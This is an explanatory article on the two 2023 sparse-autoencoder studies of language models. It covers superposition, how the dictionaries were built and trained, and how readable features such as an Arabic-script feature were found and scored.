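# The first sparse dictionaries of language models (2023) and what they left unexplained

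## Neurons that respond to many things, and the idea of a sparse dictionary

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by splitting the network into pieces that people can study one at a time. In autumn 2023, two groups published a way to find such pieces in language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, rewrote the numbers that a small language model computes internally as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People could say what many of the entries stood for, such as Arabic script, strings of DNA letters or apostrophes. But the sums only approximated the original numbers, and the model predicted text less well when the sums replaced them,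 so the dictionaries explain the models only in part.

### The parts of a one-layer transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure in a form that suits this kind of study. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position to which every later layer adds its output. An attention block copies information from one position to another, so the vector at "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each position separately. It computes a few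 hundred or a few thousand weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), and adds a weighted mixture of the results back into the stream. Each of those intermediate values belongs to one neuron. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and rescales the logits into probabilities.

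Large models stack dozens of such pairs of blocks. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied has one pair, with 128 numbers in its residual stream and 512 neurons in its MLP block. It was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Robert Huben, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, estimated in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that the model has about 13 million parameters, with only about 200,000 outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits. The 512 neuron values for a single token form one activation, and Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary on these activations.

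Bricken and colleagues had practical reasons for choosing such a small model. A one-layer model probably has fewer features to find, and it takes little compute to train for a very long time. Its logits also depend almost linearly on its neurons, which makes the effect of any piece easy to calculate. It was also the next unsolved case. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors had reverse-engineered transformers that contained only attention blocks, but admitted to much less success with MLP blocks. Adding a single MLP block gives what Bricken and colleagues call "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

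Researchers usually score a language model by its next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would produce the same loss, here 2 and 4. To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they set its value to zero or to its average over many texts. They then run the rest of the model as usual and record how much the loss rises or which tokens lose probability.

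### One neuron, four kinds of text

Neurons are the obvious pieces to start with. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special directions in the space of MLP activations, so training might line up each axis with one property of the text. The residual stream has no such special axes, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix connected to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Some neurons have a single clear meaning, but this seems to be rare in language models. One of the 512 neurons in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a page from a server) and Korean text. Image models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

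Such neurons are polysemantic. Activity in the citation-and-Korean neuron is not enough to identify which of the four kinds of text is present, and ablating the neuron could disturb predictions in all four. An explanation of the model based on neurons would have to account for this ambiguity at every step. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic, the AI company behind the one-layer study, said that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but cannot say why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

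### Superposition, and why rarity matters

The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is Korean". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the term is hard to define. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

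The simplest experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" trained a small network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover all five. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

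Storing more features than there are dimensions works better when each feature is rarely active. For example, five features can be stored in two dimensions using directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. Projecting the two-dimensional vector onto a feature's direction gives an estimate of that feature's strength. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own direction gives 1, its two neighbours give 0.31 each, and the other two give −0.81. The readings of 0.31 are false because the neighbouring features are absent, an effect called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU removes the false readings and reduces the true one to 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel. After the same subtraction and ReLU, both of their readings are zero, and the absent feature between them reads 0.31. If the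 five features are independent and each is active a fifth of the time, two or more are active together on 26% of inputs. If each is active a tenth of the time, this falls to 8%, and storing the extra features may be well worth the errors on some of those inputs.

Two mathematical facts make the idea plausible for real networks, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. First, a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Second, compressing a long list of numbers into a shorter one normally destroys information, but research on compressed sensing shows that you can often recover the long list if you know that most of its entries are zero. Text seems to suit this scheme because most properties of text are absent from most tokens, and some hardly ever occur together. Bricken and colleagues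 found another neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They remark that this makes sense as a superposition strategy, because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions are perpendicular but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions and how well a decoder can recover the features, without reference to neurons. Researchers could check how the toy network stored its features because they knew the features in advance. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and Elhage and colleagues thought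 it very unclear which of their findings would carry over.

### A dictionary of directions

If superposition occurs in a language model, researchers can look for a set of directions, which should outnumber the model's neurons. Sparse dictionary learning is a method for finding such a set. Given a large collection of activations, it searches for directions such that each activation is close to a sum of only a few of them, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers don't specify which concepts to look for. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and each direction, together with its strength on every token, is a learned feature.

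The problem has no useful answer unless only a few features are allowed to be active at once. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, the dictionary had 4,096 directions for 512 neurons. Even with the directions fixed, an activation supplies only 512 numbers for working out 4,096 strengths, so countless combinations of strengths would fit equally well. Requiring a sparse combination rules out nearly all of them. Finding the sparsest one exactly is computationally intractable in general, so both 2023 groups approximated it with a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder.

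A learned feature may not be a true feature, meaning one that the model itself uses. Cunningham and colleagues hope that activations are sparse sums of some unknown set of directions, and that the dictionary will contain a near match for each of them. That is an assumption about the model, and a dictionary can fit activations fairly well even if it is false. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Their requirements were more practical. People should be able to say when each feature is active, its effect on the output should agree with that account, and the features together should explain a significant part of what the MLP block does. The difficulty is in meeting the last requirement, because every activation leaves an unexplained residual, the difference between the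 activation and the sum that approximates it.

### Why not train a readable model?

Describing a model from outside leaves a residual. Training a network whose neurons are readable to begin with would be neater, and the Anthropic group spent a good deal of time trying. *Toy Models of Superposition* had listed three strategies: build models without superposition, apply dictionary learning to models that have it, or combine the two. The group had expected the first to work with some loss of performance, and thought that even a poor language model with clean neurons would be valuable for research. They trained models to keep few neurons active, in the extreme case allowing only one to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, even in that extreme case, where superposition is impossible.

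Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present each time, all four are equally common, and each determines the next token. Suppose first that the neuron is monosemantic and comes on only for A. A quarter of the time it is on, and the model predicts the right token with certainty, at a loss of zero. The rest of the time the model must spread its probability evenly over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average is

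(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 nats.

Suppose instead that the neuron comes on for both A and B. Whether it is on or off, two tokens remain possible, so the loss is always ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron achieves a lower perplexity than the monosemantic one, 2 against 2.28. Neither case is superposition, because the monosemantic neuron represents only one feature and the polysemantic neuron merges A and B instead of storing them separately.

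The advantage grows with the number of features. A neuron that is either on or off gives the most information when it is on for half of the possibilities. With a hundred equally likely features, a neuron reserved for one of them lowers the loss by less than 0.06 nats compared with having no neuron, while a neuron that covers fifty of them lowers it by 0.69. Training on next-token loss therefore favours neurons that respond to several features, even without superposition.

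The example is too simple to show by itself that no architecture could produce readable neurons, but it is persuasive because it accounts for what happened in the experiments. Earlier work by Anthropic researchers also supports the argument. SoLU, an activation function designed to align features with neurons, made more neurons interpretable but seemed to make others less so. The argument also depends on the loss. Under mean squared error, which penalises the squared distance between a prediction and its target, a monosemantic solution can do as well as a polysemantic one, and sometimes better. Language models do not train on that loss, but a sparse autoencoder does, with an added penalty for using many features. The group therefore left the language model unchanged and imposed sparsity on a separate network that described it.

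### From the toy models to October 2023

Researchers had applied dictionary learning to word vectors years before 2022, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues used it on the residual stream of a transformer. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, gave researchers a reason to look for more directions than dimensions. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge (2022), of the AI safety company Conjecture, posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known directions and found, somewhat to their surprise, that a simple sparse autoencoder recovered those directions. Their results on a real six-layer language model were inconclusive, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and suspected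 that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model of width 256, which many readers had taken more seriously than he intended.

In informal posts beginning in June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Huben partially replicated the interim report, first on artificial data and then on small transformers. By July, posts from this work reported hundreds of readable features in a small language model, and higher automated scores for the learned features than for the alternatives. This work led to the September paper, which Sharkey supervised. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two openly available models with 6 and 24 layers. Bricken and colleagues, who had pursued sparse autoencoders as one of several approaches, published on 4 October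 and credited Sharkey's group with singling out the method.

Huben believed that each team had been pleasantly surprised to find the other on the same track, and he counted the two papers as a form of replication. Together they support the claim that sparse autoencoders produce readable features in different models and at different places inside them. They are weaker evidence that the features come from the models rather than the method, because both teams used nearly the same one and would have shared its distortions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, published a third test the same month in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on another one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons and a smoother activation function than ReLU. A significant fraction of the features were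 interpretable, and he concluded that the core results "seem to replicate".

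## How the 2023 sparse autoencoders were built and trained

Bricken and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Nanda all trained the same kind of network. A sparse autoencoder takes one activation, computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, scales each feature's direction by its strength, and adds the results to approximate the activation. Training adjusts the weights until the approximations are close and most of the strengths are zero. The autoencoder receives only activations, not the text or the next token, so its features need not affect what the model predicts. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage because they could use each feature's effect on the predictions as an independent check.

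### Collecting the activations

To collect training data, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one chosen place. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages from the Pile and saved the 512 neuron values after the ReLU for each of 250 tokens per passage, or 10 billion tokens in all. They shuffled the saved activations so that each training batch mixed unrelated passages. Training used just over 8 billion of them, without repeats, in a million steps of 8,192 each. They found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

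At two bytes per number, 10 billion such activations take up about 10 terabytes. Nanda had no room for a full set, so he kept a pool of activations from 1.5 million passages of 128 tokens, drew shuffled batches from it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. The Anthropic group had advised him to avoid putting tokens from the same passage in one batch. It is unclear how much shuffling matters. For *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023), Arthur Conmy trained more autoencoders on Nanda's model. To his surprise, the three he trained without shuffling did better than his best shuffled runs. He did not recommend skipping the shuffle, and most of his runs were short, at about 245 million activations.

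### From activation to reconstruction

Write *x* for an activation, a vector of *n* numbers, and let the dictionary have *m* features. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the strength of feature *i* is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ holds the feature's *n* encoder weights, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The vector b, called the pre-encoder bias, is a learned centre for the activations. The number cᵢ is the feature's encoder bias. When it is negative it works as a threshold, because the weighted sum must exceed −cᵢ before the feature becomes active. Because of the ReLU, no strength is ever negative. The reconstruction is

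x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, a vector of length 1. The unexplained residual is x − x̂. The loss for one activation is

loss = (1/n) ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the residual, and dividing by *n* turns the sum into an average. The other term is the L1 penalty. Researchers choose its coefficient, λ, which sets how much each unit of strength adds to the loss. Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, then changes all the weights and biases in small steps to lower the average loss over a batch. Cunningham and colleagues simplified this design by leaving out b and using each feature's direction as its encoder vector.

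An autoencoder with 4,096 features, trained on the one-layer model's 512 neurons, has about 4.2 million parameters. That is about twenty times as many as the model has, not counting its token embedding and unembedding matrices.

The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the L1 penalty without making anything sparser. Doubling every direction and halving every strength halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues at first rescaled each direction to length 1 after every step, but this undid part of Adam's update. They got a slightly lower loss by also removing the part of the gradient that would change a direction's length. The rescaling is still necessary because a step perpendicular to a direction lengthens it slightly. Nanda left out the rescaling by mistake and warned that this may have affected his other results.

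### Why the L1 penalty favours few features

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose b is zero and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: horizontal (1, 0), vertical (0, 1), and slanted (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals the slanted direction at strength 2, or the horizontal direction at strength 1.2 plus the vertical direction at strength 1.6. Both descriptions have zero squared error, but the total strength is 2.0 with the slanted feature and 2.8 with the other two, so the penalty is smaller for the one-feature description.

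Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes only in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A penalty on squared strengths would have a slope, but it would favor the wrong answer. The penalty would be 4 for the slanted feature alone, 4 for the horizontal and vertical pair, and only 2 for a blend of all three at strengths 1, 0.6 and 0.8.

The L1 penalty can also favor the wrong features. Suppose a model forms the activation (1, 1) from the horizontal and vertical features, each at strength 1. The slanted feature at 1.25 and the horizontal one at 0.25 produce the same activation, but their strengths add up to 1.5 instead of 2. The penalty therefore favors this second pair, even though it has just as many active features and isn't the pair the model used. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation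 Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the recovery guarantees of compressed sensing depend on conditions on the directions, which nobody can check for a language model. The penalty also pulls active strengths below the values that would fit best, which adds to the reconstruction error.

### Detecting a feature among its neighbours

The encoder has to find the description with the lowest loss using only one weighted sum and one threshold per feature. Suppose first that the weights are tied, so each feature's encoder vector is its own direction. On (1.2, 1.6), the slanted feature's output is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, which is correct. On (0, 2), which is the vertical feature alone at strength 2, its output is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 when it should be zero. An encoder bias of −1.6 brings that to zero, but it also cuts the correct output on (1.2, 1.6) from 2 to 0.4.

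An untied encoder can do better on this pair. The slanted feature should have a reading of 0 on (0, 2), where the plain weighted sum is 1.6, and a reading of 2 on (1.2, 1.6), where the sum is 2. Multiplying the sum by 5 and subtracting 8 gives both readings, 8 − 8 = 0 and 10 − 8 = 2. The encoder weights are therefore (3, 4), five times the feature's direction, and the bias is −8.

However, those weights give the right answer only at that strength. When the slanted feature is present at strength 1, its activation is 0, and at strength 3 it is 7. If the encoder vector is tilted instead, to weights (1.67, 0) with no bias, the slanted feature's activation is correct at every strength and unaffected by the vertical feature, but it is wrongly 1.67 when the horizontal feature is present at strength 1. No setting works in every case, because the slanted feature can stay inactive for the other two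 at all strengths only if neither of its weights is positive, and then it is never active.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse combination of features, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. The result holds when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder learns one fast rule for all inputs instead of solving each one separately.

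With hundreds of dimensions, an encoder vector can tilt away from its feature's direction in many more ways, and in trained encoders it does. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters. The features had similar directions, but their encoder vectors were further apart, which reduced false readings of one feature when another was present. In Nanda's dictionary the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder vector and its direction was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. He argues that the best direction for detecting a feature matches the direction that represents it only if all the features are perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

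Cunningham and colleagues tied their weights because they expected each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be nearly the same. Tying also halves the memory the weights need and leaves only one direction to interpret. It did not reduce performance on the residual stream, but it did on MLP activations, where they kept more features by untying the weights.

In the comments on *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben added that tying the encoder and decoder weights makes ablation cleaner, because subtracting a feature's direction times its reading from the activation reduces that reading to zero, ignoring the bias. His co-author Aidan Ewart was less convinced, pointing out that an untied encoder can subtract the reading along one direction from the reading along another, which could remove noise when two overlapping features never occur together. The evidence favours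 untied weights on MLP activations, but neither option is clearly better on the residual stream.

### The three setups compared

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | One layer, ReLU neurons | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | One layer, GELU neurons (a smoother function than ReLU) |
| Where the activations come from | MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
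| Numbers per activation | 512 | 512 and 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Activations used in training | 8 billion | 5 to 50 million | 2 billion |
| Features in the dictionary | 512 to 131,072 | Half to 8 times the numbers per activation | 16,384 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Untied | Tied | Untied |
| Treatment of dead features | Resampled from poorly reconstructed activations | None | Weights re-initialised |

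Training time also varied. A run by Cunningham and colleagues took under an hour on a single graphics processor, while Nanda's took about twelve hours. The projects differed in so many ways that comparing their results cannot show which choices mattered. Bricken and colleagues did not rigorously test their own modifications, which they had added at different times and which could interact. They justified them with intuition and anecdotal evidence.

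After he had trained his autoencoders, Nanda noticed a drawback of using neuron activations. The MLP block's output weights compress 2,048 neuron values into 512 numbers, so three quarters of the activation space's dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. The proportion is the same in the model Bricken and colleagues studied, where 512 values become 128. Squared error weights mistakes in those dimensions as heavily as any others, so the dictionary uses part of its capacity on them. Nanda suggested training on the block's output instead, which would also make the autoencoder four times smaller.

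### Centring the activations

Neuron values after a ReLU are never negative, so the activations cluster around a point away from zero. Without the vector b, the features would have to reconstruct that common offset on every token, which would increase the L1 penalty. If (3, 4) were added to every activation in the two-dimensional example, the slanted feature would need an extra strength of 5 each time. Subtracting b = (3, 4) before encoding and adding it back after decoding makes that extra strength unnecessary. Bricken and colleagues started b at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, and adjusted it during training.

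Anthropic's group added a learned bias to the input and output of its sparse autoencoders because of experiments on artificial data, described in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The group generated sparse data from a known number of features, compressed it into 32 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of many sizes. They then plotted reconstruction error against the information needed to write down the dictionary and the feature strengths. The curve turned back sharply, or "bounced", at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features. When the data included an offset, sparse autoencoders showed no bounce until the group added both biases.

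### Reviving dead features

The ReLU is flat below zero, so a feature that outputs zero on every activation gets no gradient, and its encoder weights cannot recover from this "dead" state. In artificial data, the Conjecture group found that dead features appeared when the L1 coefficient was too high or the dictionary too large. Bricken and colleagues also attribute them to high learning rates, small batches, redundant data and long training. Cunningham and colleagues did not revive dead features. As a result, in an MLP-layer dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons.

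Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling them. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they identified features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. They replaced the feature's direction with that activation, rescaled to length 1. They pointed its encoder vector the same way, at a fifth of the average length for living features, and set its encoder bias to zero. They also reset Adam's record of past gradients for those weights. Each revived feature therefore tended to start where the autoencoder did poorly, but it responded only weakly at first, which limited the disturbance to other features. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made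 training diverge.

Nanda re-initialised the weights of any feature active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Conmy compared this method with the Anthropic scheme on dictionaries of about 131,000 features. He found the Anthropic scheme clearly better, judged by how well the language model predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activations. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value after each resampling and raising it again over 1,000 steps helped further.

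Many features became very rare without dying completely. In some wide dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a large group of features that were active on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and the researchers regarded them as a by-product of training. About 60% of Nanda's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of those had almost the same encoder vector. A reader of his post suggested that they were still dying. A feature's weights change only when it is active, so the rarer it becomes, the more slowly it dies. In *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Templeton, Batson and Henighan wrote that these rare features took up most of the capacity of very wide autoencoders, which made it hard to scale up further. Later methods greatly reduced the problem. Shi and colleagues report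 that 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 when they trained dead features on the remaining reconstruction error and initialized the encoder with the decoder's directions. Without such measures, up to 90% of features can die.

### Choosing the penalty and the dictionary size

Researchers have to choose the L1 coefficient and the number of features before training, and they cannot tell from the loss whether they chose well. In the Conjecture group's tests on artificial data, autoencoders recovered the known directions with coefficients spanning almost a factor of ten. Below that range, they reconstructed the data excellently but learned the wrong directions. Larger dictionaries also needed larger coefficients, so researchers had to search over both settings together. Nanda's first autoencoders failed because his coefficient was too high and nearly every feature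 died.

There are no known directions to compare against in real activations. Cunningham and colleagues varied the coefficient and found a smooth trade-off between the number of active features and the accuracy of the reconstruction, with no kink to mark a best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations. Bricken and colleagues tried the information measure that had worked on artificial data, but it did not generally agree with how readable the features looked. They relied instead on reconstruction error, on how many features were alive and how often each was active, on toy models, and on reading the features. Because readability helped them select the training method, a high share of readable features in the final dictionaries is weaker evidence about the language model than it would be if they had fixed every setting beforehand.

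### Why they chose a weak method

Sparse coding, the older approach, has no encoder. It holds the directions fixed while it searches for the strengths that give the lowest loss on each activation, usually through many small corrections. Then it updates the directions and repeats. In the two-dimensional example, with a small L1 coefficient, this search gives the slanted feature a strength of zero on (0, 2) and close to 2 on (1.2, 1.6). It is equally accurate at other strengths.

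Bricken and colleagues tried several of these stronger methods before settling on one they call weak. They chose it partly because an encoder computes all the strengths in a single pass, which makes 8 billion activations manageable. They also worried that an iterative search might be strong enough to recover features that the language model itself cannot read from its activations. An MLP block applies a linear map and a ReLU, as the autoencoder's encoder does, so the two should be about equally good at separating overlapping features. In its May 2023 update, Anthropic had already leaned towards sparse autoencoders for such reasons, although it found them more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. According to Ewart's comment on Huben's comparison, Anthropic also found that dictionaries trained with FISTA, an iterative algorithm, had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity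 but worked less well.

The argument about strength applies better to deep models such as Pythia than to the one-layer model. In a deep model, later MLP blocks apply a linear map and a nonlinearity to the residual stream. In the one-layer model, nothing after the MLP block applies a ReLU, and the neuron values go almost linearly into the logits, so an encoder with a ReLU may already be stronger than anything the model applies to those activations. O'Neill and colleagues later trained encoders with extra hidden layers on GPT-2 activations and obtained more interpretable features than with the standard encoder. A stronger encoder therefore does not necessarily make features harder to interpret, though their interpretability does not show that GPT-2 uses them.

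The weak encoder also adds error even if the dictionary is perfect. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states formally that the amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best strengths for every activation. Otherwise, some of the unexplained residual arises because the encoder fails to use directions already in the dictionary.

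## The features they found and how readable they were

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features, and people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Bricken and colleagues did this in most detail for A/1/3450, feature 3,450 in their main dictionary for the one-layer model. It is active mainly on text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. They checked how often the script is present when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the script is present. They also checked whether the feature's effect on the model's predictions is consistent with that interpretation, and whether any single neuron responds to the same text.

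### The Arabic-script feature

Counting hits and misses takes a way to recognise Arabic script that doesn't involve the feature. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic script in its own blocks, so a short program can do it. The researchers gave each string *s* the score

log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. For a string of only Arabic characters, P(Arabic | s) is 1. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the ratio is about 770 and its natural logarithm is about 6.6. If a string contains any other character, P(Arabic | s) is one in ten billion, so its score is strongly negative.

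Of the tokens that activate the feature, 81% are Arabic, compared with about 0.13% if the feature had nothing to do with the script. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above a strength of 5. Even that 25% is about 190 times the rate among randomly drawn tokens.

A/1/3450 misses some Arabic. In one set of random examples, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and A/1/3450 is usually active only on the second, while another feature covers the first. Catching every Arabic token would take the whole group of features. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's strength had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's score (cut off at zero), where 1 would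 be perfect agreement.

The one-layer model's logits are nearly linear in its neurons, so multiplying the feature's direction by the MLP's output weights and then by the unembedding matrix gives an estimate of how much each token's logit changes per unit of the feature's strength. For A/1/3450, most of these values are close to zero. A small separate cluster, far above zero, appears to consist of Arabic characters and their fragments.

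These numbers could overstate what the feature does, because its effects might be too small to matter or it might be active only where other features have already ruled Arabic out. To check, Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature by subtracting its direction times its strength from the activation at every token. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. On examples where the feature was about half as strong, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. Because they subtracted the feature from the true activation, the unexplained residual stayed in place, so the result does not depend on the reconstruction's accuracy.

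They also held the feature at the highest strength they had observed while the model continued the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". The model wrote Arabic script instead of more numbers.

No neuron is specific to Arabic script, which turned up only once among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons. The feature's direction has a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, on 27 neurons, and its three largest weights are all negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature is the one that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. Nanda found that most features in his dictionary were also spread across many neurons. Leaving out the very rare features, about 4% had directions mostly accounted for by a single neuron, another 4% depended on two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread more widely.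 He had expected far more features to line up with a few neurons.

### DNA, base64 and apostrophes

A feature for DNA sequences, A/1/2937, had a correlation of 0.80 with its detector, slightly higher than the Arabic feature's. The detector looks for strings made only of the letters A, T, C and G. In a grid of random examples, all but two of the disagreements between the feature and the detector were DNA that the detector had missed, for instance because of the space in "TGG AGT". The feature is also active on the "5'-" that biologists write before a sequence. This prefix isn't DNA, but ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting the DNA that follows it.

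The base64 feature, A/1/2357, had a correlation of only 0.38 with the detector for base64 text. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the detector, which accepts any run of letters, digits, plus signs and slashes. That includes hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. But the base64 feature also misses single digits inside base64 strings, which activate another feature. Either a poor detector or a narrow feature can lower the correlation, so the researchers still had to read the examples.

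They chose these features, which they call cherry-picked, because a detector for a fixed set of characters is easy to write. There is also a feature for text about fantasy games, but nobody can recognise such text from a list of characters. The detailed cases prove that clean features exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

Cunningham and colleagues also picked out individual features in the Pythia models. To find one for apostrophes, they looked for the features most active on an apostrophe in a test sentence. They skipped the top two. One mainly read a single unusually large coordinate of the residual stream, and the other responded to apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien". The feature they chose is active mostly on apostrophes, especially when strongly active, and its weaker activations include other punctuation. Ablating it mainly lowers the logit of "s", the token that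 completes "let's" and most possessives. By contrast, the residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes responds to many other tokens at low and middle values.

### One rater and 162 features and neurons

To find out what a typical feature is like, Bricken and colleagues first set aside 168 dead features and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored a random set of the remaining features, mixed with neurons, without being told which was which.

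A neuron can seem to have one meaning when people look only at the examples that activate it most, but turn out to have several when they look at weaker ones. The researchers thought they had made this mistake in their earlier work, so this time they divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn interpreted each feature using the whole range, then scored each interval against that interpretation. He could give up to 14 points: 3 for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the most active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the tokens the feature makes more likely fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

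He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis for the typical neuron. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but called that cut-off very subjective.

A gap of 12 points is too wide to blame on sample size. A bigger problem is that Jermyn was the only rater, belonged to the team, and had helped write the rubric. He did not know which items were features, but someone who had worked with these dictionaries could probably often tell a sparse, specific feature from an ordinary neuron. Up to 6 of the 14 points also depended on his own confidence and how narrow his interpretation was, and the procedure did not test that interpretation on new text.

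Nanda's check was much smaller but came from outside the team. He looked at the first eight features in his dictionary that were not extremely rare, and six seemed interpretable. One responded to titles and headlines. Another was active on phrases such as "and I" and raised the logit of "'ll". Others responded to a particular current token, such as "though", or a particular previous token, such as "de". He said he had not studied this rigorously. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of interpretable features is about 35% to 97%. His sample also excluded the very rare features, which made up most of his dictionary and which he did not find interpretable.

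### Using a language model as the rater

Later dictionaries have millions of features, far too many for people to read. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source system in which language models write and grade the interpretations. Both 2023 groups had already used language models this way on a smaller scale, adapting a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published a few months earlier.

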